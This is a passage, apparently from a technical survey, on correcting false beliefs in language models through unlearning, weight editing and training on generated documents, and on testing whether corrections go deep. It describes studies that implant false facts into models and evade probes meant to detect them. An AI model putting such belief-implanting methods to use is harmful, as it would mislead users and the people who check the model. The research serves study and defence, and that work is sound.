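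Li and colleagues found the effect in language models. Before unlearning, their model answered that one of the invented authors typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered that she mainly writes in English. To see whether this was typical, they sampled many alternative answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. The most likely alternatives were also the closest in meaning to the original answer. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these alternatives more probable. Gradient ascent later damaged the whole model and made them improbable too, while under NPO their probability stayed high.

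Their remedy is to suppress the model's own likely alternatives along with the target. In the version for single tokens, the program pushes down a mixture

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\,q,$$

where $e_y$ puts all its weight on the target token and $q$ spreads its weight over the model's most probable tokens at that point. In the version for whole answers, the model writes several confident answers to each question, and the program adds them to the material to forget.

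The whole-answer version usually did best, though not always by much. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget 5% of the data, this version scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for a model retrained without the data. When the model had to forget 10%, the whole-answer version scored 0.64 and NPO scored 0.63.

These tests reward a model for forgetting a subject entirely, but correcting an error should leave the rest of the subject intact. If the false answer is "one year" and the model's confident alternatives include the correct answer, "two years", this remedy will suppress both. To prevent that, someone would have to know the correct answer and remove it from the list of alternatives first.

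Liu and colleagues, who described the corpus with the red and blue shoes, search for a model's most probable wrong answers and train it to prefer the right answer to each of them. A model can satisfy that preference just by making the wrong answers less likely, so they also add the ordinary loss on the right answer. On PopQA, the set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, the combination raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 16.3% to 48.6%. Preference training alone lowered it to 13.1%, and ordinary training on the right answers alone raised it to 38.5%. They worked with base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and found that assistant models had less room to improve.

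### Suppressing the belief behind an answer

A wrong answer may be only a consequence of a false belief. For example, a model may say that a haulier can shred its timesheets after 18 months because it falsely believes they must be kept for only one year. Suppressing that answer leaves the belief in place, so Niwa and colleagues try to target the belief itself.

The model receives a question and an answer with a gap between them. The text before the gap reads "The concise fact to solve the problem is that", and the text after it states the answer. Whatever fills the gap counts as a false belief if the answer is the model's own wrong one, and as a true belief if the answer is right.

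A model that fills the gap from left to right may write something plausible that does not lead to the answer. Niwa and colleagues therefore look for a belief $b$ with a high value of

$$P(b \mid \text{text before}) \cdot P(\text{text after} \mid \text{text before}, b).$$

They call the procedure forward-backward beam search.

1. For the next token of the belief, the program takes the eight most probable candidates.
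2. It lets the model finish the sentence from each candidate, and measures how probable the given answer would then be.
3. It adds the logarithms of the two probabilities, with weights that shift from the first to the second as the sentence grows. At the setting they used, the first counts for about 57% at the beginning and 43% at the end.
4. It keeps the best four candidates and moves on to the next token.

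The training step then changes the weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(y_{\text{wrong}}, b_{\text{false}} \mid x)\big] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(y_{\text{right}}, b_{\text{true}} \mid x)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss on the belief and the answer together and $\mu$ is 0.5. The first part is gradient ascent on the false belief, and the second is ordinary training on the true one.

In one case, OLMo had to pick the animal with the best camouflage in the Sahara and chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird. The search produced the belief that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand. A data attribution method instead returned a training text that said deserts contain very little food, which does not explain OLMo's choice.

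The experiments used three models, each with about 7 billion weights, and three sets of questions. Training covered questions whose text and answers both appeared in the models' pretraining data. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on questions the researchers kept out of the correction. "Answers only" applies the same objective to the wrong and right answers without any beliefs, and "training texts" applies it to texts found by attribution and to the supporting evidence for the right answer.

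| Model and question set | Unchanged | Answers only | Training texts | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, HotpotQA | 42.9 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| OLMo, SciQ | 68.9 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| OLMo, OpenBookQA | 71.7 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| Pythia, HotpotQA | 34.3 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 38.5 |
| Pythia, SciQ | 57.3 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Pythia, OpenBookQA | 63.5 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| RedPajama, HotpotQA | 36.5 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 38.5 |
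| RedPajama, SciQ | 48.6 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 52.6 |
| RedPajama, OpenBookQA | 64.5 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 68.2 |

The largest gain Niwa and colleagues report on unseen questions is 9.6 points, for OLMo on OpenBookQA. That figure compares suppressing beliefs with suppressing only answers, which made every model worse on unseen questions. Compared with the unchanged model, the gains from suppressing beliefs are 2.0 to 4.2 points.

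On the questions used for the correction, the models correctly answered 87 to 94% of those they had previously got wrong, but gave wrong answers to 4 to 11% of those they had previously got right. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 3.6 points because the models had made few mistakes on these questions before the correction.

It is less certain that the method finds beliefs the model already held. Only 20 to 32% of the wording of the extracted beliefs matched the pretraining data, and Niwa and colleagues conclude that the models had formed most of these beliefs by combining information. But the prompt requires a reason for a given answer, and a model can invent one as it responds. No human judged whether the extracted beliefs were plausible.

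The "true" beliefs have a similar weakness. If a model knows only the one-year rule and has to justify the answer that the haulier may not shred after 18 months, it might write that the period is five years. The training would strengthen that belief because it leads to the right answer.

The main limit is that the model does not discover its own errors. It supplies the reasons, but people have to identify which of its answers are wrong and provide the right ones.

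### Editing the weights that store a fact

Model editing usually targets a single fact, written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Directive 2002/15/EC, minimum retention period, one year". Most methods rely on evidence that certain layers work somewhat like a lookup table. Such a layer multiplies its input $k$, which represents the subject, by a weight matrix $W$, and the result carries information about the subject to later layers.

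1. A program locates a layer that matters for the answer.
2. It records the layer's input $k$ for the subject.
3. It searches for an output $v$ that would make the model give the new answer.
4. It changes $W$ so that the input $k$ now produces $v$.

The simplest change that does this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k},$$

since $(W + \Delta W)k = v$. For any other input $k'$, the output also moves, by $(v-Wk)$ times $k^\top k' / k^\top k$. If that ratio is 0.3 for another directive on road transport, its output shifts 30% as far, in a direction chosen for a different law. ROME, an early editor, shapes the change to disturb typical inputs less, and the later AlphaEdit confines it to directions that other facts hardly use.

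*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested such editors by letting the models write out full answers. The table shows results for a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. SCR stores the new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt, so it is not an editor in this sense.

| Method | Edited question | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
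|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, long series of edits | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaEdit, long series of edits | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR, long series of edits | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Ren and colleagues found that even a single edit often failed. The edited reasoning model might start with the new answer and then reason its way back to the old one, or invent an explanation to reconcile the two. After 100 edits, ROME had reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics almost to zero, while AlphaEdit had left it intact.

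Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the damage occurs because a model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction varied at least four million times as much as the weakest in every layer they list. A disturbance too small to matter in a strong direction can exceed the normal variation in a weak one, and if successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number. Larger distortions went with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, a related editor, but not reliably for AlphaEdit.

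Newer editors may avoid the collapse. *ALOE* (2026) reports that after series of up to 1,301 edits with its editor, models still gave the new answer in at least 95.5% of cases, and at least 98.1% of unrelated answers stayed stable. The tests covered three models and three sets of facts. On one of those sets, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their edits.

A model can score well on these tests and still be damaged. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to each of several models. In three of five combinations of model and editing method, every edit held and unrelated answers appeared unaffected, yet the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to chance level. In another case, a cautious form of fine-tuning left the MMLU score unchanged. But Anand also measured how strongly the model preferred its own remembered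 answer to one in a retrieved passage. Before the edits, this preference varied a lot from fact to fact. Afterwards it varied 36% less, even for unedited facts, so the model had become worse at deciding when to believe a document, which it needs to do to check its beliefs against evidence.

Editing experiments also rarely test error correction. Hase and colleagues observe that nearly all of them replace a true answer with a false one, and cite earlier work in which implanting falsehoods was easier than correcting mistakes. Getting a model to place the Space Needle in London is therefore little evidence of how easily its misconceptions can be corrected.

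### Fine-tuning on documents that state the correct claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on new text with the ordinary training loss. Slocum and colleagues used it to implant false facts, but the same steps can implant true ones.

1. The developer writes a description of the facts. For the directive, it would state the two-year period, mention the corrigendum and explain what follows for an employer.
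2. A language model proposes types of document in which these facts might appear, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each type.
3. It writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
4. The training program fine-tunes the model on the documents as if they were more pretraining data.

Here the program raises the probability of the right answer, which lowers the probability of competing answers, including "twelve months". The documents can also spell out consequences that the model may or may not pick up from an edit to one fact. For example, one document might describe a haulier who shreds timesheets after 18 months and fails an inspection.

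The method requires a lot of text and training. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents for a typical fact, and Sutradhar and Roger note that each fact takes a separate fine-tuning run. The training also leaves detectable traces in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that comparing a model's activations before and after such training reveals what the documents were about.

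### What else should change when a belief goes

None of these methods contains a rule for which other beliefs should change. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on that question since the 1970s, and the standard theory dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents a person's beliefs as a set $K$ of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on this set:

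- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes the belief $p$ and adds nothing.
- Expansion, $K + p$, adds $p$ and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever contradicts it.

Revision is a combination of the other two. Before adding $p$, one removes its negation:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

Changing a model's belief from "the period is one year" to "the period is two years" should take two steps. The first, contraction, removes everything that implies the period is not two years, including the old belief. The second, expansion, adds the new belief. Gradient ascent resembles contraction alone, while a simple edit resembles expansion alone and may leave "one year" intact in contexts the edit does not affect.

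Contraction can require removing more than one belief. Suppose a model believes that swallows are fish, that fish have gills and that swallows have gills. To remove the last belief, the model must also give up one of the other two, because together they imply it. The theory's guiding idea is minimal change, which means giving up as few beliefs as possible. When there is a choice, the model should normally keep general laws over single facts because the laws explain more. Here, it should keep "fish have gills" and drop "swallows are fish".

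The swallow example comes from *BeliefBank* (2021), which applied this idea without changing the model's weights. The system stored a model's answers in a separate memory, along with rules such as "if X is a bird, X has wings". A program then flipped the answers that strongly conflicted with the rest. When the system reminded the model that a swallow is not a fish, the model correctly answered that swallows don't have gills.

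A belief's origin matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. If a reliable source later confirms that she did have a child, the reader should believe that again, but should not go back to believing in the son and daughter from the novel. The classic theory gets this wrong, because under one of its postulates, restoring a removed belief also restores every belief lost with it. In a language model, discrediting a source should weaken everything learned from it. The French text of the directive is a milder case, because the corrigendum discredits one number and leaves the other articles unchanged.

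For a model that believes in the one-year period, the related beliefs should change as follows.

| Related belief | If "one year" is only removed | If "two years" replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| The haulier must still have its timesheets 6 months after the period they cover | Open | Keep |
| It may shred them after 18 months | Open | Reject |
| It may shred them after 30 months | Open | Keep, unless national law sets a longer period |
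| Employers must record working time | Keep | Keep |
| The French text of 23 March 2002 gave one year | Keep | Keep |

The first row is easy to get wrong. The duty to keep six-month-old timesheets followed from the one-year rule, but it also follows from the two-year rule, so it should survive the correction. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this kind of case with all the evidence in the prompt. Models had to choose a candidate with priority or, if there was none, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When another candidate now had the best claim, ten models switched correctly 93.1% of the time on average. When the original candidate also had the highest score, and so was still right, they answered correctly only 46.7% of the time. Writing out a short line of reasoning raised this to 74.5%. The models tended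 to reject a conclusion when one reason for it was withdrawn, and changing the weights might well have the same effect.

### Why the theory is hard to apply to language models

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with treating model editing as belief revision, several of which concern what the right result of an edit would be. One is that the rational response to new information depends on what else the model believes. Suppose one model believes its country requires employers to keep records for five years, and another has no such belief. After learning the two-year minimum, only the second should conclude that the haulier may shred after 30 months. A test with one correct answer for all models would mark one of these two wrong even though it reasoned well.

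It can also be unclear what follows from a new fact. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could treat both as American, both as Canadian, or both as some other nationality. The problem is worse for more fundamental beliefs. Nobody can say what else would have to be true if the moon were made of cheese, so nobody can write a test that checks whether the model's other beliefs changed correctly.

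Edits also typically lack context: they give a question and answer without the source or evidence that a sensible person would want before changing their mind. If the model learns only the new answer, "two years", it has no basis for distinguishing a correction from a second misprint. Generated documents can supply this context by describing the corrigendum.

Working out consequences also takes computation, which at some point is better used for other things. Hase and colleagues argue that researchers should compare editing methods given equal computation.

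To measure how far editing falls short, researchers designed a test in which the correct result is known. They trained a model with 83 million weights on artificial sentences about 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For instance, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. A separate statistical program calculated how a perfectly rational reader of the same sentences would change its probabilities after each new fact.

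They then edited the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. One edit changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should also have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. Across all the edits that should have altered a related answer like this, the model gave the new fact correctly every time but the related answer correctly only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. A larger model might do better, since this one had not properly learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edits.

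### Cost, precision and side effects

| | Gradient ascent | Weight editing | Fine-tuning on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must supply | The wrong answers, and material to keep | The right answer to each question | The right claim and its main consequences |
| Cost | A short training run | A calculation for each fact | Thousands of documents and usually a training run for each fact |
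| Precision | Suppresses one wording, but similar ones may rise | Good on the edited fact with the best editors, poor on its consequences | Can cover any consequence the documents describe |
| Side effects | Broken text; may suppress the right answer too | Damage that builds up over many edits and that standard tests can miss | Readable traces of the documents' subject |

These entries come from different experiments on different models, so they are a rough guide. Unlike the three methods, retrieval slows the model down in use, because the system has to search for facts and the model has to read them. But adding a fact takes almost no time, and in the tests by Ren and colleagues, retrieval beat every method that changed the weights. A developer who only needs a product to give the right retention period should probably start with retrieval. The false belief stays in the weights, though, and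 will come back whenever the search misses the relevant text.

For a belief with practical consequences, such as the retention period, training on documents looks like the best way to change the weights, provided that the developer can afford it and tests show that the new belief goes deep enough. Gradient ascent makes more sense when the objective also teaches the right answer, as it did for Niwa and colleagues. Correcting a thousand misprints with documents would be expensive because each would need its own set. Editing the weights a thousand times could make the model worse at judging evidence, even if it still passes its tests.

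## Testing whether the false belief is gone

Direct questions alone can miss a false belief that remains after a correction. When asked how long a haulier must keep its timesheets, a model may answer "two years" but still write a program that deletes them after 365 days. The most detailed tests come from the opposite task. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and measured how far the model came to treat them as its own knowledge.

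### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues divide belief depth into three properties: generality (use in related tasks), robustness (surviving challenge) and internal representation. To measure these, they chose 24 false facts in four classes, based on how plausible a model should find them.

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Some honeybees break the sound barrier when they defend their colony |
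| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution |
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | In December 2024, the Assad regime in Syria crushed an uprising |

The researchers wrote several paragraphs describing each fact, its background and its consequences. They then compared a persuasive prompt, the weight editor AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

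| Test | Prompt | AlphaEdit | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectly related tasks and questions | Usually used the false fact | Mostly failed to use it | Usually used it |
| Self-examination and debate | Often gave it up | Failed under pressure | Mostly kept it, except for some egregious facts |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly read it as true | Did poorly | Mostly read it as true |
| Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods | Usually detected it | Usually detected it | Missed all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it |

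The comparison may be unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes one short fact at a time. The researchers had to break each description into single sentences, and many were still too complex for it. Changing "one year" to "two years" is closer to what AlphaEdit was designed to do.

Implants worked better when the original model found the false claim more plausible. The probability that model gave the false option in a two-option question explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success. A developer could use the same kind of probability to predict how hard a correction will be. "Two years" contradicts what the model learned about the directive but not its general knowledge of the world, so it should be among the easier claims to teach.

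These experiments tried to replace true beliefs with false ones, so they also show whether an edit removes the old belief. Kansas voters in fact rejected the amendment, and the edited model gave that answer when the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false and should use common sense. The edit had left the old belief in place. A shallow edit meant to remove a false belief will probably leave it in place too.

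The model trained on documents received the same instruction and repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Across the 24 facts, this instruction lowered belief only slightly in models trained on documents. Telling a model that its training was wrong therefore isn't a reliable way to remove a well-established false belief.

### Direct questions and rewordings

A tester should start by asking the simplest questions, such as "How long must a haulier keep working-time records?", in many wordings. The correction has failed if the model answers "one year", "twelve months" or "365 days". The tester should also give the model two descriptions of the rule, one with the correct period and one with the false one, and ask which is right. Slocum and colleagues found this comparison harder to pass than an open question.

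A few clean answers prove little. If the model still gives the false answer at a rate $p$, the chance that it gives none in $n$ independent questions is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a model still states the false belief in 5% of its answers, it has a 36% chance of passing 20 questions without an error. A tester needs 59 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. These figures assume that the questions are independent, so a tester who uses close rewordings of one question needs more.

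Slocum and colleagues discarded vague answers, which makes sense when the question is which of two claims a model favours. After a correction, discarding them can distort the result. Suppose that 4 of 40 answers give the false period of one year, 6 give the correct period of two years, and 30 are too vague to classify. The false answer makes up 40% of the classified answers but only 10% of all answers. The tester should report all three counts. If the aim was to teach the right period, the 30 vague answers are failures too.

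A model can answer every direct question correctly even when the correction is shallow. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 texts that either paraphrased one description or were generated from many different document prompts. The variety made little difference to scores on direct questions but greatly improved how well the models used the fact they were taught in other contexts. In another test, a model told to pretend that a false fact was true also did well on direct questions, but did poorly once the researchers told it to examine its reasoning.

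### Consequences that never mention the claim

The answers to the next questions should depend on the retention period, but the questions should not mention it. To test for the false belief that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, Slocum and colleagues asked about safety rules in commercial kitchens and for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out.

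For the directive, the tester could ask whether a haulier broke the rules by destroying its March 2025 timesheets in June 2026. It did, because it had to keep them until the end of March 2027. A model that says the haulier acted properly is still using the one-year period.

Asking the model for an estimate can reveal the same error. Suppose a haulier has 200 drivers who each fill in one timesheet a week. It must have about 20,800 timesheets on file (200 drivers × 104 weeks). An answer near 10,400 suggests that the model still holds the old belief.

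When Slocum and colleagues asked about consequences, they told the language model grading the answers to count any answer that didn't mention the false fact as agreeing with the truth. That rule works for surprising falsehoods, because a model that believed one would rarely leave it out. But an answer about timesheets would pass if it avoided mentioning the length of the period. Each question should therefore be one that a model with the false belief would answer differently from a model with the true one.

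### Practical tasks

A model may reason correctly when it answers a question and still use the false belief when it does a task. Slocum and colleagues gave models tasks such as writing software for a smart oven or repairing a trading program. In one transcript, a model had learned from documents an invented theory that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. It built the theory into the trading program and cited the invented research behind it. The edited model mentioned Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, but not the invented theory.

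For the directive, the tester could ask for a retention policy, an office checklist and a program that clears old files. The correction has failed if the program deletes timesheets after 365 days, even if the model has just explained the two-year rule. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals gives a reason to expect this kind of failure, since training changed direct answers much more than decisions.

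### Challenge over several turns

The model should also keep its corrected belief when a user argues against it. Sutradhar and Roger use a short version of this test, in which the user asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative sources contradict it. They also ask questions that assume the opposite of what the model should believe. A tester could write, "Our timesheets are 14 months old, so the retention period is over. How should we destroy them?" The model fails if it gives instructions for shredding without correcting the premise.

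Some models give in whenever a user pushes back, so the tester should apply the same pressure to facts that nobody has edited. If the model drops the corrected answer, "two years", much more often than it drops comparable facts, the correction is weak. Going back to "one year" suggests that the model still holds the old belief, while giving a different period each time suggests that it never firmly learned the new one.

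Slocum and colleagues had models debate a second model for four turns. Models trained on documents usually defended their false beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent. More reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3 32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions, and changed sides in at most 10% of cases. Larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. Current models reason for much longer and may do better, but developers have little incentive to train them specifically to question settled facts.

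Documents had a much stronger effect than arguments. When a simulated web search returned a detailed article with the truth, the trained models' false beliefs weakened substantially. But an article that supported the falsehood similarly weakened the original model's correct belief. The tester should therefore remove documents from the prompt before testing the model's beliefs, because otherwise the test mostly measures how much the model trusts the documents.

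### Other languages

In *Learn and Unlearn*, Lu and Koehn (2025) tested whether unlearning in one language removes false information in others. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on 100 real news stories in English and on false versions of the same stories, written in a different language for each copy. The false information spread to other languages, but unevenly. The model trained on false stories in Hausa repeated the false information in 82 of 100 answers in Hausa, but far less often in other languages.

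To make the model unlearn the falsehoods, the researchers then applied gradient ascent to new articles containing the false information and trained the model normally on the true stories. When the model had learned the falsehoods in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers in all languages. The table shows the results for falsehoods learned in other languages.

| Language used for unlearning | Questions in English | Questions in the original language | Other widely used languages | Other less widely used languages |
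|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% fewer false answers | 55% fewer at first, then no further fall | 63% fewer | Smaller falls and some increases |
| The original language | 11% more | 97% fewer | Little change | 84% fewer |
| Half English, half the original language | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages increased false answers by 30% in English and by 117% in less widely used languages. Lu and Koehn suggest that gradient ascent takes a shortcut that suppresses the information in the languages used for unlearning and pushes it into the others.

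Some of the falls may come from general damage to the model. Unlearning in the original language alone reduced accuracy on general questions from 92% to 67% in English and from 77% to 51% in French. The mixed method left accuracy almost unchanged, so its results are easier to trust.

The developer must know the original language to use the mixed method. Lu and Koehn found that the developer can identify it from the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text and has a minimum of 1. A model trained on false stories in Armenian had a perplexity of 1.09 on the Armenian versions, compared with 3.43 for the original Llama.

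The directive was originally written in French, so the tester should ask about it in French, English, and at least one language that the correction did not include. The correction fails if the model still gives the one-year period in any of these languages. According to *μ²-Bench* (2026), researchers have done little work on how to evaluate unlearning across languages.

Teaching a claim may carry over to other languages better than suppressing one. Slocum and colleagues used only English documents, but their models held the implanted beliefs just as strongly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. But their model was much larger than Lu and Koehn's, and all four languages are widely used.

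### Internal representations

If the tester has a truth probe that works on similar statements, the probe should classify "one year" as true before the correction and as false afterwards. If the probe still classifies it as true, that suggests the correction changed only the model's answers.

A good probe result is weak evidence of success. Prompts made Llama's activations for most false facts look like those for true ones, yet the model often abandoned these facts when challenged. The opposite result can also mislead. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe that detected implanted falsehoods relied partly on signs of how ordinary a statement was. The generated documents often called their claims surprising, so the probe may have detected that quirk of the training text rather than disbelief.

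Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while the model wrote about a claim. In models trained on documents about one false fact, few such words appeared for that fact, but many appeared for other false facts. For the directive, these words should appear more often after the correction when the model writes that the period is one year.

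Developers should not train a model to pass the same tests they use to judge it. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using a false fact without saying the fact came from the prompt. The model then scored higher on some of their tests, but they warn that the training made those scores harder to trust.

### Return after further training

Developers often train a model further after correcting it, for example to answer customers in a certain style. Several studies show that harmless training of this kind can bring back what a model has supposedly forgotten.

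Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a Llama 2 model forget ten invented authors and then trained it briefly on one of two sets of questions. One set asked for other details about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model had been made to forget. To compare the wording of two texts, the researchers calculated

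$$1 - \frac{\text{single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other}}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

The similarity between "one year" and "two years" is 0.56 (1 − 4/9), because turning one into the other takes four edits and the longer text has nine characters. The questions about different authors averaged a similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten material, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

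With all three unlearning methods, training on similarly worded questions restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same subject. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even though the questions contained them. Training on questions of the same form restored names after a few updates. When the researchers had used Scrub to unlearn the names, training on questions of the same form restored them completely.

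An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), found that training on texts more closely related to the forgotten material restored more of it. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's more closely related sets were larger and so gave the models more training. With equal training, most of the difference disappeared. Meaningless "lorem ipsum" text restored facts about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about him did. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning made the forgotten answers much less likely to return.

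For the directive, a tester could train a copy of the corrected model on accurate questions and answers about other retention periods, and then repeat the direct questions. If "one year" comes back, that could mean the correction failed, but many real retention periods are one year, so the new training might lead any model to guess that answer. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of knowledge graphs, offers a fair comparison, in which a model that never learned the forgotten facts gets the same further training. If "one year" rises from 2% to 30% in the corrected model and from 2% to 25% in the comparison model, only five percentage points of the increase suggest that the old belief returned.

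Edits can also wear off with further training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models lost edited facts more easily than facts from pretraining, about 80% of which survived each of four kinds of further training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), training all of a model's weights erased many more edits than training a small set of added weights, and edits made with AlphaEdit were especially fragile. In one older model, however, unrelated training raised the success rate of 1,000 edits by about 3 points. These results concern unlearning and weight editing, so corrections made with documents may last longer.

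### Damage to true neighbouring beliefs

The final test checks whether the correction has damaged true beliefs. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close other facts were to the forgotten ones in the model's internal representation, and found that the closest facts were damaged most. The tester should therefore concentrate on facts that are close to the corrected belief in that representation.

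A separate EU regulation has a rule very close to the directive's. It requires hauliers to keep the record sheets from tachographs, the devices that record driving time in lorries, for at least a year. Gradient ascent on "one year" could easily damage this correct belief, and the model might then give two years for both kinds of record. The tester should also check the directive's limit of 48 hours on average weekly working time, which the correction should not affect.

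General benchmarks are a poor substitute for such questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning caused large losses of harmless knowledge close to the removed material, while scores on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, stayed fairly stable. The losses appeared even in models that had only partly unlearned their target. *PreUnlearn* (2026) makes the same point about MMLU and TruthfulQA.

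Training on documents has its own side effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real. Models trained on documents about one false fact became much worse at telling the real things from the fictional ones, although their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed. The documents' false content may have caused this, so accurate documents might do less harm.

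A model can also bring up what it has learned where it isn't relevant. After training on documents about a drug for the disease ALS, one of Slocum and colleagues' models might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting each document with a tag that the model did not have to predict, which taught it to connect the subject with the tag. A model corrected on the directive should not mention the corrigendum when someone asks for a route from Lyon to Turin.

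### A scorecard for the retention period

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how a developer might read the results. Except in the last two rows, each is the number of answers, out of 60, that rely on the one-year period. A test passes if no more than three answers do.

| Test | Before correction | After correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions and rewordings | 57 | 0 | Pass |
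| Consequences | 54 | 3 | Pass |
| Practical tasks | 51 | 24 | Fail |
| Challenge over several turns | 55 | 2 | Pass |
| Questions in French | 59 | 1 | Pass |
| Direct questions after further training | 56 | 2 | Pass |
| Probe's probability that "one year" is true | 0.94 | 0.12 | Pass |
| Correct answers about neighbouring rules | 56 | 55 | Pass |

The model still uses the old period in 40% of practical tasks. Adding up the results of the first six tests would hide this, because only 32 of the 360 answers, or 9%, rely on that period. A haulier who ran one of the model's programs could lose records that the law requires them to keep.

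The model may have failed because it copied a common coding pattern, since many programs delete files after 365 days, rather than because it still holds the old belief. The tester can check by repeating the tasks with the two-year rule in the prompt. If the programs still use 365 days, the problem is how the model writes code. If they switch to two years, the model can apply the rule but does not recall it while programming. The developer can then add training documents that use the rule in policies and code. The next round of testing will need new tasks, because a model that has trained on the old ones could pass them without having changed its belief.

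## Letting the model run its own correction

To correct the belief about the retention period, people supplied the right answer and wrote the tests. Nobody can do that for every belief in a model, so researchers have tried letting a model find its own errors, judge them and train on its own judgments. This corrects many errors that conflict with something else the model has learned, but it does little for an error the model also relies on when judging.

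### Deductive Closure Training

A model that doesn't know how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may still recognise that "Chaplin lived between 1889 and 1977" contradicts "Chaplin lived in the 21st century". In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used this ability to recognise how claims relate to correct a model's claims.

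1. The model writes a set of claims, called seeds.
2. For each seed, it writes further claims that would follow from it (implications) and claims that would contradict it.
3. It rates the probability that each claim, including the seed, is true.
4. A program looks for the most probable consistent set of truth values. If the set accepts the seed, it must also accept all the implications and reject all the contradicting claims. If it rejects the seed, the other claims can be true or false.
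5. The model trains on the claims that came out as true. For fact-checking tasks, it also trains to label the rejected claims as false.

The score of a set is the product of the probabilities of its truth values. Suppose the seed is "A haulier may shred its timesheets after 18 months", which the model rates 0.6. It rates an implication, "A haulier does not need timesheets that are 20 months old", 0.3. It rates a contradicting claim, "A haulier must keep its timesheets for two years", 0.8. The best scores are then

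$$\text{accept the seed: } 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.036,$$

$$\text{reject the seed: } 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.224.$$

The model therefore rejects a claim it had rated likely and trains on the two-year rule instead.

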